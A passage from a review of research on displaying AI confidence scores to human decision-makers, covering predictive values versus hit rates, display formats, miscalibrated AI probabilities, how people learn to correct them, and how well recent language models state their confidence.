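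This part of the analysis is less secure than the accuracy figures. The researchers did not include it in the study's public registration, and it assumes that everyone combines the two sources in the same way. It also assumes that time spent, clicks on the search link and reported use of outside sources capture any change in effort. This second assumption matters because participants spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI displayed certainty that they were true than when it displayed 0.5. If they also read less attentively in a way that these measures missed, weaker evidence could appear in the model as overconfidence.

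The second experiment also tested whether showing the probabilities helps. Participants classified 68.9% of statements correctly without the AI's assessment and 72.3% with it. The only figure they had without it was the overall share of true statements, so the difference includes the benefit of receiving any advice at all.

Accuracy was higher still, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest with its probability on the screen. When the researchers did not show people the probability and adjusted the division of cases accordingly, accuracy was 74.7%, which was not significantly different. The probability was therefore useful mainly for deciding who should handle each case, and also showing people an uncertain figure such as 0.57 added almost nothing.

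Showing people an AI's probabilities is even less useful when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and giving it web access. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the new model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, they would be right about 83% of the time, assuming they responded to the probabilities as the earlier participants had. The best division of work between people and the model would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

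## Which probability is shown, and in what form

Operators can weigh a displayed probability against their own judgement only if they know what it is a probability of. Several true figures can describe the same system, and they may differ widely. Suppose a system screens 1,000 bags, 300 of which hold a forbidden item. It raises an alarm for 80% of these and reports "safe" for 80% of the others.

| System's message | Forbidden item | No forbidden item | All bags |
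|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| "Safe" | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| All bags | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

These counts yield five percentages:

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of bags with a forbidden item that set off the alarm | 240 / 300 | 80% |
| Correct rejection rate | Share of harmless bags that the system reports as safe | 560 / 700 | 80% |
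| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are right | 240 / 380 | 63% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of "safe" messages that are right | 560 / 620 | 90% |
| Overall reliability | Share of all messages that are right | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |

An operator who hears an alarm while screening a bag needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that the alarm is correct. The hit rate, which is the probability that the system detects a target when one is present, would help someone who already knew what was in the bag and wanted to predict the system's report. A displayed probability that changes from case to case is a more specific form of the predictive value because it gives the chance that this particular alarm is correct.

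Operators can easily confuse the two kinds of probability. An operator who learns that the system catches 80% of forbidden items may conclude that 80% of alarms are right, when more than a third are false. If she makes the same mistake with the correct rejection rate, also 80%, she will think only 80% of "safe" messages are right, when 90% are. Although both figures she received are accurate, she will then trust the alarms too much and the "safe" messages too little.

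The size of the error depends on the base rate, which is the share of all bags that hold a forbidden item. If H is the hit rate, R the correct rejection rate and p the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

positive predictive value = H·p / [H·p + (1 − R)(1 − p)]

The next table keeps both rates at 80% and changes only the base rate.

| Bags with a forbidden item | Alarms that are right | "Safe" messages that are right |
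|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 99.7% |

Overall reliability is 80% in every row. A manufacturer can measure the hit rate and correct rejection rate in a laboratory, but the predictive values also depend on where the customer uses the system.

Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, about 7% of those who test positive have it. According to the research they cite, physicians have mistaken the hit rate, or the difference between the two rates, for the chance that a positive result is right.

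### Three ways to describe one detector

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested whether it matters which of these figures operators receive. They analysed data from 60 university students who did two tasks at once. The students controlled a simulated swarm of drones by using a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on a crosshair. They also had to report whether a person appeared in any of four photographs from the drones. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a person and otherwise stayed silent.

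Each student completed 50 ten-second trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. A person appeared in 15 of the 50 trials with each detector. Throughout the experiment, one group saw the detector's overall reliability on the screen, another saw its predictive values, and another saw its hit and correct rejection rates.

| Figure | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
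|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 74% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 78% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 87% | 93% |
| Correct rejection rate | 69% | 89% |

Before starting, the students had to calculate their group's figures correctly from an example, so they all knew the definitions. Nobody told them the base rate. After every trial they learned whether they had been right and how many points they had earned, up to ten for tracking and five for detection.

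Du and colleagues counted how often students followed the detector without looking at the photographs.

| Measure | Detector | Overall reliability shown | Predictive values shown | Hit and correct rejection rates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed without checking | Less reliable | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| | More reliable | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Silences accepted without checking | Less reliable | 47% | 84% | 38% |
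| | More reliable | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Correct detection decisions | Less reliable | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| | More reliable | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Total score, of 15 | Less reliable | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| | More reliable | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |
| Trust, 0 to 100 | Less reliable | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| | More reliable | 77 | 72 | 70 |

The kind of probability shown strongly affected how often students accepted the absence of an alarm (F(2,56) = 10.75, p < .001) but had no significant effect on how they responded to alarms. Students who saw hit and correct rejection rates had lower total scores than those who saw overall reliability (p = .008) or predictive values (p = .014). They lost the points in the tracking task, which they had to leave each time they checked the photographs. Detection accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between the groups.

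Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either, although it was higher for the more reliable detector. Du and colleagues suggest that their single rating scale may have been too crude, or that students judged the detector by its performance, which was the same for every group. The feedback after each trial makes the second explanation plausible. Every group saw figures of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying them raised trust.

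Du and colleagues attribute the results to how directly people can use each figure. A negative predictive value of 92% is the probability that a silence is right. To get that probability from a correct rejection rate of 69%, the student has to combine it with the hit rate and the base rate, a calculation people find very difficult. Overall reliability needs no calculation, but it does not distinguish between alarms and silences.

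The averages also suggest that students may have skipped the calculation and treated whatever figure they saw as the chance that the detector was right. The six figures that students could have applied to a silence were 69%, 74%, 89%, 90%, 92% and 97%. The higher the figure, the more often students accepted silence: 38%, 47%, 60%, 80%, 84% and 91% of the time, respectively. Students who saw the 69% checked most silences, although 92% of those silences were right. Students' beliefs about the detector would be better evidence of this mistake than their behaviour. Du and colleagues asked students how reliable they thought the detector was, but considered the answers less relevant and left them out of the paper.

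Du and colleagues also use a questionable standard for appropriate reliance. They reason that if 92% of silences are right, students should accept 92% and check the other 8%. But students cannot know which 8% to check, because all silences look alike to someone watching the tracking screen. The scoring system provides a better standard. With the less reliable detector, checking a silence could gain a student at most about 0.4 of a point on average (8% of five points), while checking an alarm could gain up to 2.3 points (46% of five). Either check would lose the student some tracking points. It therefore made sense to accept nearly every silence and check many of the alarms. The students who saw predictive values came closest to doing this, so the conclusion that they relied on the detector more appropriately still holds for silences. Du and colleagues regard the low rates of following alarms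 as a sign of too much checking, but these may have been sensible too.

### Telling operators about false alarms

Other experiments have compared people who receive such figures with people who receive none. Du and colleagues describe one by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in which an aid labelled soldiers "friendly" or "unknown". The "friendly" label was always correct, but a soldier labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Telling participants the positive predictive value had a favourable effect on trust and reliance.

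Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, found that telling people an aid's false-alarm rate can also raise trust. Their 70 participants searched sonar images for naval mines with an aid that marked suspicious areas. Half of the images contained a mine. The aid gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine at one setting and 24% at the other. It missed fewer mines at the second setting, so it was right on 83% of all images at both settings. The experimenters told half of the participants the false-alarm rate of each setting before the participants used it.

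The informed participants trusted the aid more than the uninformed participants did (F(1,68) = 4.37, p = .040), but they were no more confident in their own ability to find mines. The information did not improve their sensitivity, but it kept their bias steadier. When the aid gave more false alarms, uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine, while informed participants hardly changed.

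The experimenters read out a script that gave 24% as the share of "the trials" with a false alarm, but the figure applied only to images without a mine. In 100 images, the aid gave 12 false alarms and 45 correct ones, so 79% of its alarms were correct. Taken literally, the script implied 24 false alarms, which with the same 45 correct ones would make only 65% of alarms correct. The information raised trust even though it made the aid sound worse than it was. The script also explained that a setting with more false alarms might detect more mines, and this explanation may have raised trust more than the percentage did.

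### Counts instead of percentages

If designers know the base rate, they can calculate the predictive value and display it. Without that display, operators have to calculate it themselves from the base rate, hit rate and correct rejection rate, which few people can do. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a review by McDowell and Jacobs of many tests of this kind of reasoning. Only 4% of participants found the right answer when given probabilities, compared with 24% when given natural frequencies, which are counts of cases such as the 240 true and 140 false alarms above. Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed with natural frequencies had converted the counts back into probabilities.

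A diagram can help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, participants solved 6% of the problems correctly when the text gave probabilities and 42% when it gave counts. With a tree diagram that divided the cases into groups, these figures rose to 22% and 60%. The median time per problem was 4 minutes 36 seconds for both texts and 2 minutes 56 seconds for the tree with counts.

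People may not notice that a format has misled them. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* reports that almost nobody interpreted test results correctly when they were shown as percentages, while nearly 30% did when they were shown as counts. Yet usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two formats. If operators are equally unaware of their mistakes, designers cannot choose a format by asking operators which one they find helpful.

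All three papers tested reasoning on written problems. People took minutes to solve them even in the fastest format, so an operator who has ten seconds to respond to an alarm needs a display that shows the predictive value already calculated.

### Numbers, words and colours

Even the right probability may be hard to use when it is shown as a number. Kidd and Cooper (1985), in *Man-Machine Interface Issues in the Construction and Use of an Expert System*, observed this among users of a fault-diagnosis system. Potter, in *Interfacing the Expert*, cites their work for the claim that experts and the engineers who build expert systems have the same difficulty. According to Endsley and Kiris, Kidd and Cooper thought that words might be somewhat easier to understand but would give users less information about the knowledge behind a recommendation. They advised designers to consider how coarse the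 scale should be, whether users understand it, how much it affects their performance, and whether they need it at all. Both accounts describe a difficulty in understanding, and neither mentions an effect on confidence, speed or accuracy.

Potter adds that a probability in any form leaves the listener to decide what to do about it. This is true of "There is a 75% chance of rain today" and "It will probably rain today", but not of "Take an umbrella!" A 10% chance of a deadly disease may call for more urgent action than a 75% chance of rain. Making the number easier to read does not help the listener decide how to act on it.

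In experiments, the form in which a probability is shown has affected speed and accuracy more often than confidence or trust. Endsley and Kiris's participants decided fastest with words and slowest with percentages, but were about equally confident with each. Price found no significant difference in trust between numbers, pie charts, categories and faces. According to Du and colleagues, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared a pie chart with a random mesh pattern, each either integrated with the target display or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately and had greater sensitivity with the mesh than with the pie chart, and with integrated displays than with separate ones.

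Markus and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University compared decimal scores with traffic lights. In the email task, 53 participants saw decimals and 51 saw a green, yellow or red light beside each reply template. The researchers told both groups that the system's first choice was right 80% of the time, and it was right for eight of the ten emails.

| Emails | Top two scores | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
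|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong, scores far apart | 0.50 and 0.24 | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| System wrong, scores close | 0.57 and 0.43 | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |
| All ten emails | | 490 of 530 (92%) | 464 of 510 (91%) |

Markus and colleagues offer an explanation for the opposite results. When the scores were far apart, the wrong reply had a yellow light and the correct one had a red light, which may have discouraged participants from choosing it. When the scores were close, both replies had yellow lights, which hid the difference, so participants had to compare the replies themselves. The decimals always showed a higher score for one reply, and a third of the participants followed the wrong one.

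The evidence for this explanation is modest. Accuracy also differed on a third email, which the system had ranked correctly. Participants did better on it with decimals, and Markus and colleagues could not explain why. The p values for the three emails were .007, .012 and .039, none of which would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine emails separately. The form may have changed accuracy in particular cases, but it made almost no difference overall. Participants rated the task load at 32 out of 100 with traffic lights and 27 with decimals, which was not a significant difference. Markus and colleagues did not compare confidence or decision times.

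### Scores for answers, steps and words

A language model's answer may contain several claims and steps of reasoning, some more doubtful than others, so designers who display uncertainty have to decide which parts to score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail with a control condition. The 192 participants, 48 in each group, answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links, search the web, and take as long as they liked.

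One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. Another saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw every word shaded in red according to the model's uncertainty about it. The control group saw the same answers without scores. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their own answer and in the AI's.

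| Scores shown for | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 | Confidence in the AI's answer, 1 to 5 | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.25 | 3.58 | 67% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 4.09 | 3.50 | 66% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 3.96 | 3.44 | 67% | 65% |
| Words | 4.16 | 3.62 | 73% | 65% |

Scores for the whole answer and for the reasoning steps significantly lowered participants' confidence in their own answers, but scores for words did not. No display significantly changed participants' accuracy, the time they took, or their confidence in the AI's answers. Unlike the comparison between decimals and traffic lights, this experiment measured the effect of showing the scores as well as of their form.

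A useful display would lower confidence mainly when the AI was wrong, and these displays did not do that. With a score for the whole answer, confidence was about 0.2 of a point lower than in the control group whether the AI was right or wrong. With scores for the reasoning steps, it was 0.43 lower when the AI was right and 0.27 lower when it was wrong, although the difference between these effects was not significant. Some loss of confidence might seem appropriate because participants were wrong about a third of the time, but they did not become better at recognising which answers to doubt.

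Shading the words made participants more likely to agree with the AI, both when it was correct (89% against 83% in the control group) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). These averages imply a d′ of about 1.0 with shading and 0.9 without, so most of the change was a shift in bias towards accepting advice. Some participants said the shading helped them see what to check, while others called it visual noise.

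Participants who saw scores for the reasoning steps checked less themselves. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. A reduction in checking is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports that the same group opened links 12% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, and these rates cannot average 32%.

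Villavicencio and colleagues also report inconsistent results on trust. In a later, exploratory analysis, confidence in the AI was lowest in the control group (3.24) and highest among participants who saw scores for the reasoning steps (3.52), the reverse of the order in the main analysis. They use these figures to argue that transparent reasoning raised confidence in the AI, but the experiment is weak evidence for that claim because the main analysis found no significant difference.

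The displays also differed in content and in what their scores measured. The diagram presented arguments for and against the answer, which the other groups did not see in that form. The model estimated its own uncertainty for the whole answer and the reasoning steps, but the shading of a word came from the probability that the model would produce that word. This probability can be low when several words would do equally well, as with "doctor" and "physician", and high for a word in a false statement. Participants who read the shading as the chance that a statement was wrong would have made an error much like mistaking a hit rate for a predictive value.

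## When the displayed probability is itself wrong

Even the right kind of probability in a readable format misleads operators if its value is wrong. In many of the experiments described so far, the researchers ensured that the displayed values were accurate, but designers of real systems often cannot do this. A system is overconfident if the probabilities it displays are higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if they are lower.

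Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested displayed probabilities that were too low or too high with 126 people recruited online. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the displayed probability that it was right, and then gave a final answer. The AI identified about 70% of the photographs correctly in every group, but the displayed probabilities averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs and a questionnaire, participants judged 30 more. They never learned which answers were right.

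| Average displayed value | Followed the AI after disagreeing with it | Switches to correct advice, of 21 | Switches to wrong advice, of 9 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 points |

The paper gives the switches as rates. The counts in the table are based on the assumption that these rates are shares of all 21 correct and all 9 wrong recommendations, which fits the other results.

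Participants shown underconfident probabilities switched to correct advice about two fewer times than those shown accurate ones. Participants shown overconfident probabilities switched to wrong advice about one more time, but did not switch to correct advice more often. They had little room to do so, because people working alone were right about 65% of the time and so would have disagreed with only about seven of the 21 correct recommendations. The group shown accurate probabilities already switched in nearly six of those cases.

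Few participants noticed the error. When asked to choose whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, slightly below the one third expected from guessing. Most thought the AI was well calibrated. The wrong values changed how much participants relied on the AI, but trust in it did not differ significantly between groups.

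Every group saw a percentage, so the experiment cannot show whether a wrong probability is worse than none. The 70% group's AI was calibrated only in that its average displayed percentage matched its overall accuracy.

### Warning people about the error

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li, Yang and colleagues told participants before the practice photographs whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also received feedback on each practice photograph and learned the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now identified the error correctly.

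Participants' decisions hardly improved. Those with the overconfident AI followed it in 46% of disagreements, compared with 70% in the first experiment. They switched less often to both wrong and correct advice, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points instead of 7.2, not a significant difference. With the underconfident AI, the gain was 7.0 points instead of 6.5. Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale in the overconfident group and from 5.0 to 4.4 in the underconfident group, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

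Participants should have subtracted ten points from the overconfident AI's displayed probabilities and added ten to the underconfident AI's. The warning gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its examples described a gap of 20 points. A participant who took the example of overconfidence literally would have read 80% as 60%, which may partly explain why that group followed too little advice. The same mistake with the underconfident AI would have led people to follow more advice than before, but they did not follow significantly more. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence looks like a lack of skill. The comparison between people who received the warning and people who did not is also weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign people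 to receive the warning.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues mixed helpful and misleading confidence labels within one session. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right about half of them. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice "calibrated", but by the usual definition even a perfectly calibrated system must sometimes display a high probability beside a wrong answer. The result shows how much less people gain from advice when the label on an individual answer is misleading. It does not measure the effect of a system that is overconfident in general.

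Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label matched the advice's correctness (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed the mismatches. But everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles could also have produced such a small gap.

### Learning from outcomes

People may need more practice with feedback to correct a misleading display. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 online participants 50 trials each and told them after every trial whether they were right. Each trial began with a one-second animation of moving coloured dots. The AI then named the colour it had identified as more common and displayed a confidence value, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and earned one cent for each right judgement.

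The colours were equally common, so the animation was no help. Participants could succeed only by learning how the displayed values related to the AI's accuracy. The AI was 50% accurate in all four groups, but Li and Steyvers drew each group's values from a different pair of distributions. The table gives the middle of each distribution, converted to a percentage.

| AI's confidence pattern | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
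|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for displayed probabilities that were too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as the standard group. At first, the group shown probabilities that were too high accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the correct ones.

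The patterns were easier to learn than those of most real systems, because the values separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the best rule would have judged the AI correctly in 97% of trials. Even the standard pattern, whose values were centred correctly, was not strictly calibrated. Its distributions imply that an answer displayed at 60% was right about 96% of the time. All four groups therefore had to learn a new meaning for the numbers.

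### Expected calibration error

Li and Steyvers also tested whether participants' judgements came to match the AI's accuracy at each displayed value. They used a variant of expected calibration error (ECE). The usual version, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines, is the average gap between a system's stated probability and its actual accuracy at that probability. It measures the system alone. Li and Steyvers compared the AI's accuracy with people's judgements of it:

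ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |AI accuracyₘ − perceived accuracyₘ|

Here m is one of the 11 displayed values from 0% to 100%, n is the total number of trials, and nₘ is the number of trials with value m. Perceived accuracy is the share of those nₘ trials in which participants judged the AI correct.

Suppose the AI displays 90% in 20 of 50 trials and 50% in the other 30. In the first set, the AI is right in 70% of trials and participants judge it correct in 90%. In the second, it is right in 20% and participants judge it correct in 40%. The gap is 20 percentage points in both sets, so the ECE is 0.20. If participants learned to judge the AI correct in 70% and 20% of trials, the ECE would fall to zero even though the display still overstated the AI's accuracy, because the ECE uses the displayed values only to group the trials.

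The expected calibration error (ECE) fell significantly in all four groups (p < .001). This version of the ECE is flawed as a general measure of good judgement, though. If an AI is right in 70% of the trials with a certain displayed value, a participant who wants to be right as often as possible should accept its answer every time. That participant's perceived accuracy would be 100%, which is 30 points above the AI's actual accuracy. The flaw matters little in this experiment because the AI was nearly always right or nearly always wrong at most displayed values.

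### A model of how people read the number

Li and Steyvers explained the learning with a model that converts the displayed confidence c into the accuracy v that a participant expects:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w · log[c/(1 − c)]

The model uses log odds on both sides, as Agarwal and colleagues' model did. The intercept b represents baseline trust, and raising it increases the perceived accuracy at every displayed value. The slope w represents sensitivity to the display. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 believes the displayed number. With w = 0, the person ignores it, and with a negative w, the person treats high confidence as a sign of error.

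Li and Steyvers estimated starting averages of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A displayed 50% has log odds of zero, so its perceived log odds are 0.60, or 65%. A displayed 90% has log odds of 2.20, so its perceived log odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or 89%. The next table uses the same formula with the average values from the end of the experiment. For the first three groups, Li and Steyvers give a range of 2.7 to 2.9 for w, so the table uses 2.8.

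| Participants | b | w | Perceived accuracy at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, at the start | 0.60 | 0.69 | 29% | 65% | 89% |
| Standard, after 50 trials | 0.27 | 2.8 | under 1% | 57% | over 99% |
| Overconfident, after 50 trials | −1.9 | 2.8 | under 1% | 13% | 99% |
| Underconfident, after 50 trials | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3% | 92% | over 99% |
| Reversed, after 50 trials | 0.45 | −1.2 | 96% | 61% | 10% |

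At first, participants therefore gave the AI too much credit when it displayed low or middle probabilities, but they read high ones almost literally. These are averages, and people varied widely. By the end, participants who worked with the overconfident AI had learned that a displayed 50% usually meant a wrong answer, and those who worked with the underconfident AI had learned that it usually meant a right one.

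The perceived accuracies are estimated from participants' choices, because no participant stated a probability. In the model, someone who expects the AI to be right 65% of the time accepts its answer in 65% of such cases. A participant who expected 65% accuracy but always accepted the answer would therefore seem almost certain that the AI was right. Part of the rise in w may have occurred because participants applied their rule more consistently.

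After each trial, the model updates both numbers according to the prediction error δ. This is g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

new b = b + α_b · δ

new w = w + α_w · δ · log[c/(1 − c)]

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how much one outcome changes b and w. Suppose a participant with the average starting values sees the AI display 90% confidence and then learns that it was wrong. The participant expected 89% accuracy, so δ is −0.89. In the overconfident group, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. The AI's wrong answer therefore lowers b from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59, so the participant will read the next 90% as about 82%.

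In the overconfident group, baseline trust changed more after the AI was wrong, and in the underconfident group it changed more after the AI was right. Li and Steyvers interpret this as people paying most attention to the outcomes that best reveal the AI's pattern. On average, the model matched 75% of participants' choices.

### When high confidence signals error

Participants with the reversed pattern started below chance, at 42% accuracy, because they expected high values to accompany correct answers. They reached 69% by the end, a slightly larger gain than the standard group's, but still finished far behind every other group. The 69% average combines people who learned the pattern with people who did not. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. By that measure, 44% of the reversed group were non-learners, compared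 with less than 15% of each other group. Someone who only guessed would score above 60% about 13% of the time, so the true share of non-learners may have been somewhat higher.

By the end, the non-learners had stopped using the misleading values, with an average w of 0.01. The learners had reversed the rule, and their w fell to −2.15. After the AI was wrong, the learners changed w about 30 times as fast as the non-learners, but the two groups adjusted baseline trust at similar rates. When the numbers did not work as expected, many people evidently gave up on them instead of looking for the opposite rule.

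### Operators who rarely learn the outcome

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can mentally correct a displayed probability, designers could tolerate more miscalibration without making decisions worse. Their experiment supports this only for systems whose users quickly learn whether the advice was right. The updating rule calculates prediction error from the outcome, g, so b and w do not change for an operator who never learns the outcome. If that operator reads a displayed 90% as 89%, they will keep doing so whether the advice is right 95% of the time or 60%.

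Occasional feedback does little to reveal a display that is only moderately wrong. If a system displays 90% but is right 80% of the time, it will make an average of two errors in ten such cases instead of one. A calibrated system would also make two or more errors in ten about 26% of the time. By a standard calculation, an operator would need to know the outcomes of about 85 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the operator learns the outcome of one case in 20, that would take 1,700 cases. Operators may also see only some kinds of outcome. A baggage screener who opens only the bags that set off an alarm learns which alarms were false, but never which "safe" messages were wrong.

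Operators without feedback may compare the advice with their own opinion, as participants in Li, Yang and colleagues' first experiment had to do. This can mislead them about the system's accuracy. Suppose there are two options, the system is right 90% of the time, the operator is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Operators who treat their own answers as correct will conclude that a system displaying an accurate 90% is badly overconfident. If the operator and the system tend to make the same mistakes, the system will seem more accurate than 66%, and the operator may fail to notice real overconfidence.

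The AI's 50% accuracy also made learning easier. Participants each saw about 25 right and 25 wrong answers, and gained nothing by accepting them all. A system that is right 95% of the time makes only about two or three errors in 50 cases, which gives operators very little to learn from. Participants also had a strong reason to study the displayed value, because it was their only evidence. Operators with evidence of their own could catch some errors without feedback, but they might also pay less attention to the displayed value and learn less about it.

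### What users infer from a language model's text

Many users of language models see no probability and have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the probabilities that the models calculate internally. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

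The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal probability | AUC of participants' estimates |
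|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information that readers did not receive. Participants' estimates also had a much larger ECE than the models' probabilities, mainly because participants overestimated the answers' accuracy. The selection of questions may have increased this error, because Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across all levels of model confidence. Participants saw more low-confidence answers than usual and could not have known this. GPT-3.5, for instance, was right on only 55% of its set. The selection does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

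In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in explanations of different lengths. Participants' confidence in the answers increased when the wording was more certain, as it should. It also increased when the explanations were longer, although longer explanations did not help participants recognise correct answers.

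Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but the match did not make those answers more accurate, because participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they had good reason to doubt. The test also only simulated a system that always matches its wording to its confidence, since no participant used one.

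### How well recent models state their confidence

A designer can also prompt a language model to write a probability next to its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of these probabilities for 15 models. Its 200 multiple-choice questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

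Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst, at 0.367. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones. One volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, although a single person is a weak baseline.

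Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave probabilities near 25% or above 80%, and was severely overconfident on spatial questions and questions about the wording of texts. An operator who had learned to interpret one model's percentages would therefore have to relearn this when the model changed, and might not know that it had changed.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25%. This does not prove that all five were miscalibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, as it did in the weather task. But no perfectly calibrated model can be expected to score worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration.

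Benchmark questions have known answers, unlike many problems people want advice on. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on open mathematical problems in geometric analysis. The model selected 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and assigned a probability to each. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUC of 0.714, which means that when a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time.

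An AUC measures only the order of the probabilities. If the model had halved every figure, the AUC would have been the same, but an operator would have read the numbers very differently. Errors of this kind are the easiest to correct, because higher values still go with better answers. Participants in *Learning to Trust* corrected them within 50 trials. Designers with a large record of outcomes can correct them before anyone sees the display, by estimating b and w from the record and showing the adjusted probability.
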